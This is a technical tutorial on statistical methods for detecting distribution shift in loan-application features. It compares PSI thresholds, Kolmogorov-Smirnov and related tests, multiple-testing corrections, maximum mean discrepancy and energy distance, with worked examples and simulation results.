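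Karasan and Hekimoğlu derive the corresponding results for KL, which is about half as large as PSI when there is no shift, and JS, which is about an eighth as large. In their 10,000 simulated pairs of samples with ten bins, PSI averaged 0.0183, close to the predicted 0.0180. (They give the sample sizes as 500, but the prediction matches samples of 1,000.)

The same PSI value can therefore be weak or strong evidence of a shift, depending on the sample size. In the three-band example, PSI was 0.063. If the current sample has 50 applicants and the reference sample is very large, chance alone produces a value at least that high about one time in five. With 500 current applicants, this happens less than once in a million times.

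The KS and Wasserstein-1 distances are also biased upward, so they average above zero even when nothing has changed. With 50 current observations and a very large reference sample, the KS distance then averages about 0.12, and Wasserstein-1 averages about 0.18 standard deviations if the feature is normally distributed. Halving either average takes four times as many current observations, while halving the average PSI takes only twice as many.

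More categories also mean more bias. NannyML drew samples of 5,000 and 1,000 from the same distribution and found that JS rose steadily as the number of categories grew from a few to about 60. In another simulation, with 200 categories and 7,000 observations in each sample, this noise hid a large increase in one category. The largest change in any single category's share, which NannyML calls the L-infinity distance, detected the increase.

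The software library DataEval corrects Wasserstein-1 for this bias by measuring the distance between the training and validation data and dividing later distances by that value. It reports a shift when the ratio exceeds 1.4. This works only if later batches are about as large as the validation sample. If the training sample is very large, the average distance without a shift is proportional to 1/√m for a batch of size m. A batch half the size of the validation sample then has a ratio of about √2, or 1.41, even when the distribution hasn't changed.

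### The 0.10 and 0.25 thresholds

Banks commonly judge PSI by two fixed thresholds. A value below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for further investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. Potgieter and colleagues trace these thresholds to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis, who also coined the name "population stability index". Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that banks use them without considering the probability of a false alarm or a missed shift.

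The chi-squared formula shows how much those probabilities depend on sample size. With ten bins, 50 current applicants, a very large reference sample and no shift, PSI exceeds 0.10 in about 83% of samples and 0.25 in about 19%. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this case and found that PSI exceeded 0.25 in 24% of samples, more than the formula predicts, because the formula is inaccurate for such small samples. With five bins, PSI exceeded 0.25 in 2% of samples. Large samples avoid these false alarms. Du Pisanie and Visagie ran a million simulations without a shift at each of four sample sizes, from 1,000 to a million, and PSI never reached 0.10.

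When a feature's distribution has not changed, the population stability index (PSI) tends to decrease as sample size grows, so larger samples can use lower thresholds. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* instead says that PSI tends to increase with sample size and that larger samples may need higher thresholds.

Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift, with a true PSI of 0.10 and ten bins. The estimate reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. Since the true PSI is well below 0.25, the 0.03% rate is a failure to detect the shift, as they present it, only if a shift of this size should trigger a rebuild. The 55% rate is the more serious problem, because small samples exaggerate the shift.

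Fixed thresholds are also hard to carry over from one distance to another. The default threshold in Evidently AI is 0.1 for PSI, KL and the Jensen-Shannon distance. For small shifts and natural logarithms, though, KL is about half of PSI, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is about the square root of PSI/8. A KL of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a PSI of about 0.2, and a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.1 to a PSI of about 0.08.

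### False alarms in daily monitoring

The bias causes more false alarms when many features are monitored every day. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with the Adult Income dataset, which has 14 features and about 30,000 records after cleaning. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data as the reference, so there was no shift. Singh computed PSI with ten bins and set the alarm threshold at 0.2. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm over five runs, alongside the chi-squared formula's prediction if any of 14 independent features can trigger an alarm.

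| Batch size | Days with an alarm, out of 30 | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 29 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | Less than 0.01 |

The formula explains the result for batches of 50, but it predicts far too few alarms for larger ones. The most likely reason is that it assumes well-filled bins, while some of these features have sparse or empty ones. For example, more than 90% of the people in the dataset have no capital gains, so they all fall in the same bin however the bins are chosen, and the bins for everyone else will be nearly empty in a small batch.

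Singh concludes that PSI is suitable only for batches of more than about 200, but that cutoff is specific to this dataset and these settings. With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the formula alone predicts 6.7 days with false alarms for batches of 200, as many as it predicts in the table for batches of 100.

### Thresholds that depend on sample size

According to du Pisanie and colleagues, Yurdakul and Naranjo recommend replacing the fixed thresholds with critical values from the chi-squared distribution. With ten bins and a false alarm rate of 5%, the critical value is 16.9 × (1/n + 1/m). If the reference sample is very large, this is 0.34 for 50 current applicants, 0.017 for 1,000 and 0.00017 for 100,000.

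Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked such critical values in simulations with 200 observations in each sample. The false alarm rates were 5.6% for PSI, 6.1% for KL and 4.3% for JS, fairly close to 5%. When the mean rose by a quarter of a standard deviation, PSI and KL detected the shift 32% of the time and JS 27%. They suggest JS for lenders who particularly want to avoid false alarms. But the three distances are nearly multiples of one another when shifts are small, so much of the difference in these rates probably comes from how well the chi-squared approximation fits each distance. With 1,000 observations in each sample, all three detected the shift about 96% of the time.

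These critical values solve the problem of false alarms, but in large samples PSI can exceed them even when the change is too small to matter. Du Pisanie and Visagie considered 100,000 applicants in ten equal bins, with one bin falling from 10% to 9.5% and another rising to 10.5%. PSI is only 0.0005, and few lenders would rebuild a model because of such a change, yet PSI exceeds the 5% critical value 99.99% of the time.

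Du Pisanie and Visagie therefore propose that the lender first decide how large a change is acceptable. Their statistic is the largest relative change in any bin that matters to the lender, max |q̂ᵢ − pᵢ|/pᵢ. Suppose the lender accepts relative changes of up to 20%, and only the six best of ten risk groups qualify for a loan. The lender should then react to an observed change of more than 43% with 1,000 applicants, or 22.3% with 100,000. The critical value approaches the chosen tolerance as the sample grows, so even with a large sample the test does not flag changes that the lender considers harmless.

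The Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) of Potgieter and colleagues also includes a tolerance. It treats the reference shares as known:

PRS = Σ (q̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ

The lender chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any bin's share, and a multiple of it, Mδ, that would be serious. The method then calculates two critical values for the PRS. If no bin's true share has changed by more than δ, the PRS exceeds the upper value in, for example, at most about 5% of samples. If the true shares have changed by Mδ, the PRS falls below the lower value in about 10% of samples. A result below the lower value is green, one between the two values is amber, and one above the upper value is red.

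Potgieter and colleagues applied the method to loan portfolios from a South African financial company. One portfolio had 50 borrowers in five grades, with 10 expected in each, and the actual counts were 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI was 0.31, high enough to require a new model under Lewis's thresholds. The result was amber under the PRS and green under Yurdakul and Naranjo's critical values.

That last result depends on the assumed size of the reference sample. Potgieter and colleagues calculated Yurdakul and Naranjo's critical values as if the reference sample also had only 50 borrowers, although the PRS treats the reference shares as exact. With a very large reference sample, the critical values would be half as high. A PSI of 0.31 would then exceed even the critical value for a 1% false alarm rate, which would be 0.27.

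The recommended formula for δ also weakens the case for the PRS. Potgieter and colleagues describe δ as the lender's tolerance for risk, but they make it proportional to 1/√m. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal grades, it allows a change of only 0.15 percentage points per grade. With ten equal bins and their settings, the red threshold is about 24.4/m, the same as in an ordinary chi-squared test with a false alarm rate of about 0.4%. The threshold therefore keeps shrinking as the sample grows, and tiny changes eventually turn the result red.

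The lender can avoid this by choosing δ without regard to sample size. If δ is two percentage points and there are ten equal bins, the red threshold falls toward 0.04 as the sample grows, but not below it.

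## When is a difference in single features more than sampling noise?

A lender who finds a KS distance of 0.15 between old and new incomes needs to know how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. For many distances this depends on the shape of the income distribution, but for the KS distance one short formula covers every continuous feature.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

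D = max |F̂_P(t) − F̂_Q(t)|

Here F̂_P(t) and F̂_Q(t) are the shares of the reference and current samples at or below t, and the maximum is over all values of t.

We compute D by sorting all n + m incomes from lowest to highest and going through them with a running total that starts at zero. The total goes up by 1/n at each reference applicant and down by 1/m at each current one. It equals the gap between the curves, and D is its largest absolute value. D therefore depends only on the order of the "reference" and "current" labels, not on the incomes themselves. Every order is equally likely if P = Q, the observations are independent and no two values are equal. Under these conditions, the distribution of D depends only on n and m, so it is the same for age or loan size as for income.

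For large samples, the running total multiplied by √(nm/(n + m)) behaves like a Brownian bridge, a continuous random path that starts and ends at zero, as *Finite sampling inequalities* (2015) explains. The chance that such a path gets further than λ from zero is about 2 exp(−2λ²). Setting this equal to α gives the approximate critical value:

D_α = √(−ln(α/2)/2) · √((n + m)/(nm))

At α = 0.05 the first factor is 1.358, so with n = m = 100 the critical value is 0.192. The lender's gap of 0.15 has a p-value of about 0.21 and is not unusual. With 1,000 applicants in each sample the critical value is 0.061, and with a million it is 0.0019, so even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

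The formula is less reliable for small samples. Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values*, quotes an early study in which Hodges found the approximation "highly inaccurate" for samples of 12 and 13 to 18 observations. Viehmann gives a numerically stable way to compute exact p-values.

Even an exact test can have a false alarm rate well below 5%, because D can take only certain values. With 100 observations in each sample, D is a multiple of 0.01, so it has to reach 0.20 to exceed 0.192, and the actual false alarm rate is 3.6%. With ten observations in each sample, D has to reach 0.7, and the rate is 1.2%.

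*Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) proves that when the two samples differ in size, some changes in distribution make the test less likely to reject than if nothing had changed. In one example, a test at the 0.05 level has a power of 0.045.

### Ties and tails

The KS test assumes that observations are independent and that the feature is continuous, so ties have probability zero. But incomes are often rounded to the nearest thousand, so many applicants have the same value.

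Ties make the usual p-value too large. If the lender broke each tie at random, the running total would pass through extra points, and D could only stay the same or rise. The usual calculation is correct for that D, so it gives too large a p-value for the smaller D with the ties left in. The effect is greatest for a yes/no feature. If half of all applicants own a home and each sample has 100 applicants, the KS test has a false alarm rate of about 0.6% instead of 5%, and it loses power as a result.

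*Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) reports this problem with binned radiation readings. A permutation test would solve it, because every shuffle keeps the ties. The paper also examines adjusting the p-value threshold, which takes less computation.

The test is also weak in the tails, because it uses the same critical value everywhere although the gap between the curves varies most near the median and least at the ends. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) describes the resulting uneven sensitivity. With 100 applicants in each sample and no shift, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.071 at the median, so the critical value of 0.192 is 2.7 standard deviations. At the 95th percentile, the standard deviation is 0.031, so the same critical value is 6.2 standard deviations. If the richest 5% of applicants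 stopped applying, the true gap would be only 0.05, and each sample would need about 1,500 applicants for the critical value to fall that low.

### Other tests for a numerical feature

The Cramér-von Mises (CvM) test adds up the squared gaps at every observation instead of taking only the largest gap. If zᵢ is the i-th smallest value in the pooled sample, the statistic is

CvM = nm/(n + m)² · Σ (F̂_P(zᵢ) − F̂_Q(zᵢ))²

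The Anderson-Darling (AD) test also adds up squared gaps, but gives more weight to those in the tails:

AD = nm · Σ (F̂_P(zᵢ) − F̂_Q(zᵢ))² / (i(n + m − i))

The denominator is small at both ends of the pooled sample, where i or n + m − i is small. When the distribution has not changed, the denominator is proportional to the variance of the gap, so every term has the same average. The sum leaves out the largest value, where both curves equal 1. Like D, both statistics depend only on the order of the observations.

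A test of means, such as Welch's t-test, divides the difference between the sample means by its standard error:

t = (x̄_Q − x̄_P) / √(s²_P/n + s²_Q/m)

Here x̄ and s² are the mean and variance of each sample. In large samples, the test rejects at the 0.05 level if t is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests*, Linden (2026) simulated three kinds of change. Each dataset had 4,000 unequally weighted observations, which carried about as much information as 2,400 equally weighted ones. The table shows how often each test detected each change at the 0.05 level.

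| Change | KS | CvM | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the center of the distribution | 99.6% | 82.8% | 91.2% |
| In the tails | 13.7% | 7.2% | 91.4% |
| All values rise by 0.1 standard deviations | 53.6% | 61.8% | 64.8% |

A test of means would detect the uniform rise about 67% of the time, slightly more often than AD. The other two changes were symmetric and left the mean unchanged, so a test of means would detect them only about as often as it raises false alarms. *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests for Assessing Covariate Balance* (2026) finds that the best test for differences in the center and the best test for differences in the tails stay the same when there are more than two groups, as when a lender compares several months at once.

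KS's advantage in the center is less reliable than AD's advantage in the tails. When Linden estimated weights from the data, as an analyst might to make an old sample resemble a new one, AD detected a central change 78% of the time and KS 64%.

KS has difficulty detecting a change in spread because the two cumulative curves cross. One is higher on the left and the other on the right, and D uses only the larger gap. For a normally distributed feature, a 50% increase in the standard deviation produces a largest gap of about 0.10, the same as raising the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation. *A rank-based Cramér-von-Mises-type test for two samples* (2018) advises against KS for changes in spread. A test of means also misses such changes if the mean stays the same, and a single mistyped income can hide a real rise in the mean by inflating the standard error.

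Rolke (2024), in *Power Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data*, compared many tests in 100 two-sample cases, with 500 observations in each sample, and found that none performed well in all of them. In one case, the distributions had the same mean, skewness and kurtosis but different variances. KS detected the difference 14% of the time, CvM 16% and AD 39%. Kuiper's test, which adds the largest gaps in each direction between the two empirical distribution functions, detected it 55% of the time. The Epps-Singleton test, which compares averages of sines and cosines of the data, did best at 77%.

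Two tests by Zhang, based on likelihood ratios, had the highest average power for continuous features. But each reached at least 90% of the best test's power in only two-thirds of the cases. Rolke therefore recommends a small selection of tests with different strengths. An analyst who runs four tests and reports the smallest p-value will raise too many false alarms, unless a permutation test uses that p-value as its statistic.

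### Pearson's chi-squared test for categories

Loan purposes have no natural order, so a cumulative curve makes little sense for them. Pearson's chi-squared test compares the count in each category with the count expected if both samples came from one distribution:

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E

The sum runs over every category in both samples. O is the observed count, and E is the category's total count multiplied by the sample's share of all observations.

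Suppose that of 100 old applicants, 50 want a car, 30 want home repairs and 20 have medical bills, and that the counts for 100 new applicants are 40, 30 and 30. The expected counts in each sample are 45, 30 and 25, so X² = 3.11. With C categories and no shift, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. With three categories, the 5% critical value is 5.99, and the p-value here is 0.21. The same shares with 300 applicants in each sample would give X² = 9.33 and a p-value of 0.009.

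PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m) gives nearly the same number, 3.14, because the two statistics are approximately equal for small shifts. Some analysts multiply by m instead, which treats the reference shares as exact. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) shows that this raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32% with five categories and equal sample sizes. Comparing current counts with reference shares in a one-sample chi-squared test has the same effect.

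As with PSI, the chi-squared approximation needs an expected count of about five or more in every cell. In Ba's simulations with five categories and 100 observations in each sample, PSI's false alarm rate was 5.8%, slightly above the intended 5%. Rolke merges neighboring bins until each has a combined count of at least five. Categories without an order have no neighbors, so the analyst has to decide which ones to merge.

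An exact test avoids the chi-squared approximation, which can be poor when counts are small. Suppose that a rare loan purpose appears in none of 100 old applications and five of 100 new ones. The expected count is 2.5 in each sample, and the chi-squared p-value is 0.024. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a random shuffle of the 200 applications would put all five in the same sample. This probability is 5.9%, so the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level. For a sparse table with many categories, a permutation test with X² as the statistic also avoids the approximation.

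The chi-squared test also works for a numerical feature divided into bins, but using more bins usually reduces its power. Extra bins add random variation to X², often without adding much evidence of a shift. In Rolke's variance example, the test detected the change 59% of the time with ten equal-width bins and 33% with 50.

### False alarms across many features

With 100 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no shift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the average number of false alarms is five. If the features are correlated, the average is still five, but the false alarms tend to occur together. With 100 identical features, for example, there is a 5% chance of 100 false alarms and a 95% chance of none. Repeating the tests every day adds more false alarms.

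The Bonferroni correction means testing each of d features at level α/d. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most the sum of the individual chances, which is d × α/d = α. This bound holds however the features depend on each other, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction over less conservative methods.

Correcting for the number of features lowers the power of each test. With 100 features, each test has a level of 0.0005, and the KS critical value for two samples of 100 rises from 0.192 to 0.288. Bringing it back to 0.192 would take about 225 observations in each sample. Adding more features has less effect, since 10,000 features raise the critical value for samples of 100 only to 0.359.

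The Bonferroni correction also requires more shuffles in a permutation test. With 100 features, the threshold for each p-value is 0.0005, but 999 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.001, however much a feature has changed. The lender needs at least 1,999 shuffles to reach the threshold.

Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms but causes more shifts to be missed. The reported results do not support the claim about false alarms, because the KS test raised them on an average of 0 to 0.4 days out of 30 both with and without the correction. Without a correction, 14 independent tests at the 0.05 level should raise at least one false alarm on about 15 of those days, so the software probably applied a correction in both cases.

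When features are strongly correlated, Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. A permutation test can account for the correlations. The analyst shuffles applicants between the two samples, keeping each applicant's features together, and records the largest KS statistic across all features after each shuffle. A feature counts as shifted if its actual statistic is larger than 95% of these maxima. With 100 identical features, the critical value is about the same as with one.

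### Holm's method and the false discovery rate

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, also under any dependence between the tests. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with α/d, α/(d − 1), α/(d − 2) and so on, and reports features as shifted until a p-value exceeds its limit. The first comparison is the same as Bonferroni's, so Holm's method can identify more shifted features but is no better at detecting whether any feature has shifted.

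The false discovery rate is a looser standard. It is the average share of false alarms among the reported features, counting the share as zero when there are no reports. To keep it at most α, the Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/d. It then reports the k features with the smallest p-values.

The table shows the five smallest p-values in a made-up example with ten features and α = 0.05. The other five are above 0.2.

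| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Bonferroni reports one feature, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Without a correction, the lender would report all five.

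The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d restores the guarantee under arbitrary dependence, but for 100 features this sum is about 5.2, which cancels much of the gain in power. If nothing has shifted, every reported shift is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of at least one false alarm.

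The methods can give very different results when many features have shifted. Suppose 20 of 100 independent features rise by 0.4 standard deviations, each sample has 100 observations, and the lender uses a test of means. The average results are approximately as follows.

| Method | Shifted features found, out of 20 | False alarms among the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 0.04 |
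| Benjamini-Hochberg | 10 | 0.4 |

A lender who would rebuild a model after a single alarm should prefer Bonferroni or Holm. A few false alarms matter less if an alarm only leads someone to look at a plot. Ba recommends Benjamini-Hochberg to choose which features to report, then a distance to measure how far each has shifted.

### When to test features one at a time

Per-feature tests work well when a few features shift a lot, and they identify those features, so the lender knows whether to look at incomes or loan purposes. Singh added up to 20 years to age, one of 14 features. The KS tests detected the shift on up to 90% of days. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares all features at once, almost never detected it with its default settings.

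Per-feature tests are poor at detecting a small shift spread over many features. The table compares two methods on two shifts in 100 independent features, with 100 observations in each sample. One method tests each feature's mean separately with a Bonferroni correction, and the other adds up the squares of all 100 t statistics and tests the total.

| Shift | Power of separate tests | Power of the total |
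|---|---|---|
| One feature rises by 0.8 standard deviations | 99% | 65% |
| Every feature rises by 0.1 standard deviations | 24% | 90% |

In the first row, random variation in the other 99 features partly hides the shift in the total. In the second, no single feature provides much evidence, but 100 weak pieces of evidence add up.

Real shifts are often somewhere in between. Rabanser and colleagues applied KS tests with Bonferroni correction and MMD to the raw pixels of sets of images, altered by adding noise, rotating the images or removing some of one class, among other changes. With 100 current images, the KS tests detected 36% of the shifts and MMD 28%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 54% and 55%. The similar results surprised the researchers because the Bonferroni correction had to account for 784 pixels in one dataset and 3,072 values in the other.

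Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* that tests of single features cannot detect a change that affects only the correlations between features. No correction helps in this case, because each feature keeps its own distribution.

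## How can all the features be compared together?

Suppose a lender rescales income and loan size so that each has a standard normal distribution. The two features are independent among past applicants but have a correlation of 0.9 among new applicants, while each feature's own distribution stays the same. The share of applicants who are above average on both features rises from 25% to 43%, and the share with an above-average income but a below-average loan falls from 25% to 7%. A KS test on each feature can't detect this change, however many applicants there are.

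The lender could multiply the two features and test the product as a third feature. But 300 features have 44,850 such products, and some changes involve three or more features at once. The lender could instead compare whole applicants, usually through similarities or distances between pairs of them.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two applicants are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

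k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between the two applicants' features, and σ is the kernel's width, or bandwidth. The score is 1 for identical applicants and close to 0 for applicants many widths apart.

The mean embedding of P is a function that gives the average similarity between any profile t and an applicant drawn from P. With a Gaussian kernel, it has the same shape as a smoothed density curve. In the correlation example with σ = 1, the mean embedding of P is 0.30 both at (1, 1), a high earner who wants a large loan, and at (1, −1), a high earner who wants a small one. The mean embedding of Q is 0.40 at (1, 1) and 0.23 at (1, −1).

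MMD is the distance between the two mean embeddings. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that its square depends only on average similarities:

MMD² = E k(r, r′) + E k(c, c′) − 2 E k(r, c)

In this formula, r and r′ are independent draws from P, c and c′ are independent draws from Q, and E denotes the average. MMD² is large when applicants resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble applicants from the other. In the correlation example, it is 0.333 + 0.417 − 2 × 0.349, or about 0.051.

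The name comes from an equivalent definition. MMD is the largest difference between the mean of f under P and its mean under Q, where f can be any function from a certain class of smooth functions. Other classes give two of the earlier distances. Functions whose rises and falls add up to at most 1 give the KS distance, and functions whose slope stays between -1 and 1 give the Wasserstein-1 distance.

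The f with the largest difference, called the witness function, is proportional to the mean embedding of P minus that of Q. It therefore shows where the current sample has too many or too few applicants. Gretton and colleagues plotted it for a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails, so the function was negative at the center and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution is denser, and positive in between.

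A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because it cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails. With a characteristic kernel, a large enough sample will reveal any fixed shift, but the lender's sample may be far too small.

### The test by hand

We estimate MMD² from samples by replacing each average in the formula with a sample average and leaving out each applicant's similarity to itself. This estimate is unbiased, so unlike the distances for single features, it averages zero when nothing has changed, which means it is often negative in that case.

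Suppose there is one feature, the reference values are 0 and 1, the current values are 2 and 3, and the kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/2). The steps are these:

1. The similarity within the reference sample is k(0, 1) = 0.607.
2. The similarity within the current sample is k(2, 3) = 0.607.
3. The four similarities between the samples are k(0, 2) = 0.135, k(0, 3) = 0.011, k(1, 2) = 0.607 and k(1, 3) = 0.135, with an average of 0.222.
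4. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.769.

A permutation test compares this with the other ways to split the four values into two pairs.

| Split | Estimate of MMD² |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 against 2 and 3 | 0.769 |
| 0 and 3 against 1 and 2 | −0.124 |
| 0 and 2 against 1 and 3 | −0.645 |

The actual split has the largest of the three estimates, so the p-value is 1/3. With only three splits, it could not have been lower, even if the current values had been 2 million and 3 million. Three observations in each sample give 10 splits and four give 35, so equal-sized samples need at least four observations each for the test to be able to reject at the 0.05 level. The minimum p-value with four is 1/35, or about 0.029.

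Early versions of the MMD test used either thresholds that were accurate only in large samples or bounds so conservative that they reduced the test's power to detect a difference. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) proves that setting the threshold with permutations keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level at any sample size.

### The width of the kernel

The choice of σ can decide whether the test detects a shift. The table shows MMD² in the correlation example for five values of σ. The last column divides MMD² by the standard deviation its estimate would have if both samples came from the reference distribution, with 100 applicants in each. A test at the 0.05 level rejects when the estimate is more than about 1.6 to 2 of these standard deviations above zero.

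| Width σ | MMD² | MMD² in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 7.3 |
| 1.6 | 0.027 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 0.2 |

With a width of 0.01, almost no two applicants count as similar, so the estimate depends on a handful of near-identical pairs. With a width of 10, nearly all applicants count as similar, the kernel is approximately 1 − ‖a − b‖²/2σ², and MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the two means divided by σ². MMD with a very wide kernel therefore measures little more than the difference in means, and this shift leaves the means unchanged.

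The usual default is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between observations in the pooled sample. Here that is about 1.6, which works well, though 1 would be better. Gretton and colleagues called the heuristic a compromise between the two extremes, and it was still a common choice when *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) appeared. Shuffling applicants between the samples doesn't change the median distance, so a permutation test is still valid with this choice of σ.

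The median reflects the overall spread of the data, but a shift can occur on a much smaller scale. Suppose half of the applicants are households and half are companies with far higher incomes. Just over half of all pairs then consist of a household and a company, so σ is roughly the gap between the two groups. A kernel this wide blurs any change among the households. *Gaussian Approximation for High-Dimensional Weighted and Two-Sample U-statistics with Size-Dependent Kernels* (2025) notes that the appropriate width depends on how smooth the difference between P and Q is, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

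As with PCA, the result depends on units unless the analyst rescales the features. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the pooled sample keeps the permutation test valid. An analyst who uses the reference sample's standard deviations instead must recompute them after every shuffle.

Changes in correlation are also harder to detect with many features than with two. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) cites a proof that when features far outnumber observations, MMD permutation tests can miss any shift that leaves the marginal distributions unchanged. The tests then respond mainly to the means of the features and the sum of their variances.

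### Tests that combine several widths

An analyst can try several widths instead of one, but reporting only the best result would raise the false alarm rate. MMDAgg, proposed in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, runs a test for each width and reports a shift if any of them rejects. Each test uses a specially chosen cut-off, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) explains, and together the cut-offs keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. Tests with similar widths usually agree, so the cut-offs can be less strict than a Bonferroni correction would require.

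More kernels do not always help. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, found that some random subsets of five kernels had more power than the full set of 20 on a standard artificial dataset. In another experiment, adding the weaker of two good kernels to a third gave more power than adding the stronger one, because the stronger one largely duplicated what the third already measured. They also cite experiments in which MMDAgg gained nothing from using 100 or 1,000 kernels instead of 10.

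Their method, DUAL, splits the data in half. It uses the first half to find kernels that separate the samples well without duplicating one another. On the second half, it calculates a vector U of MMD² estimates, one per kernel, and combines them as

T = n² Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ U

where Σ contains the variances of the estimates and the covariances between them, scaled by n². Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ prevents two kernels that measure the same thing from counting twice. DUAL then keeps only the parts of the sum whose sign is the same in both halves of the data. If nothing has changed, each part has about a 50% chance of being kept. DUAL applies the same rule to the simulated no-shift values that set the threshold, so the selection does not raise the false alarm rate.

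DUAL had more power than MMDAgg and three other tests on all three two-sample problems that Zhou and colleagues tried, even though it used half the data for training. One problem was artificial and the other two involved images, so the results may not hold for a table of loan applications. An analyst can also train a neural network to supply the kernel, which is closely related to training a classifier to tell the samples apart.

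### Energy distance

The energy distance uses distances between applicants instead of similarities:

energy distance = 2 E‖r − c‖ − E‖r − r′‖ − E‖c − c′‖

If one sample is 0 and 1 and the other is 2 and 3, the average distance between the samples is 2 and the distance within each is 1, so the estimate is 2 × 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. The other two ways to split the four values each give −1, so the p-value is again 1/3.

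The energy distance is zero only if P = Q, provided that both distributions have finite means. For a single feature, it is twice the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative curves. The Cramér-von Mises test also uses squared gaps, but it adds them up at the observations, so it doesn't depend on the feature's units.

Statisticians developed the energy distance separately from MMD, but Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the two are versions of the same thing. To see why, choose any fixed profile z and use the kernel

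k(a, b) = ½ (‖a − z‖ + ‖b − z‖ − ‖a − b‖)

When we put this into the formula for MMD², the terms with z cancel, leaving half the energy distance. Conversely, MMD² with a Gaussian kernel is half the energy distance we get if we measure the distance between two applicants as 2 − 2k(a, b).

This second distance never exceeds 2, however different the applicants are. A mistyped income of $10 million therefore has little effect on MMD with a fixed Gaussian kernel, but it can dominate the energy distance.

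The energy distance is convenient because it has no width to choose, but the usual version does fix another setting, the power to which every distance is raised. It sets this power to 1, though any power between 0 and 2 gives a valid test. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that tests with other powers can detect some shifts better. At exactly 2, the formula compares only the means.

### Wasserstein distance with many features

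With many features, as with one, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of equal size, we compute it by pairing each reference applicant with a current one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Sorting both samples gives the best pairing when there is only one feature, but with several, a computer has to search for it, and the time grows roughly with the cube of the sample size. A permutation test repeats this search after every shuffle.

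A more fundamental problem is that samples fill a high-dimensional space very slowly as they grow. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over a 10-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r¹⁰, so balls of radius 0.42 around 1,000 reference applicants cover less than half of the cube, wherever those applicants are. At least half of the distribution must therefore move more than 0.42 to reach the sample, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between the sample and the distribution it came from is at least 0.21. With a million applicants, it is still at least 0.10.

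With more than two features, this error generally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving it takes eight times as many observations with three features and 1,024 times as many with 10. The error in MMD with a Gaussian kernel shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any number of features, though *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) shows that MMD tests also lose power as the number of features grows.

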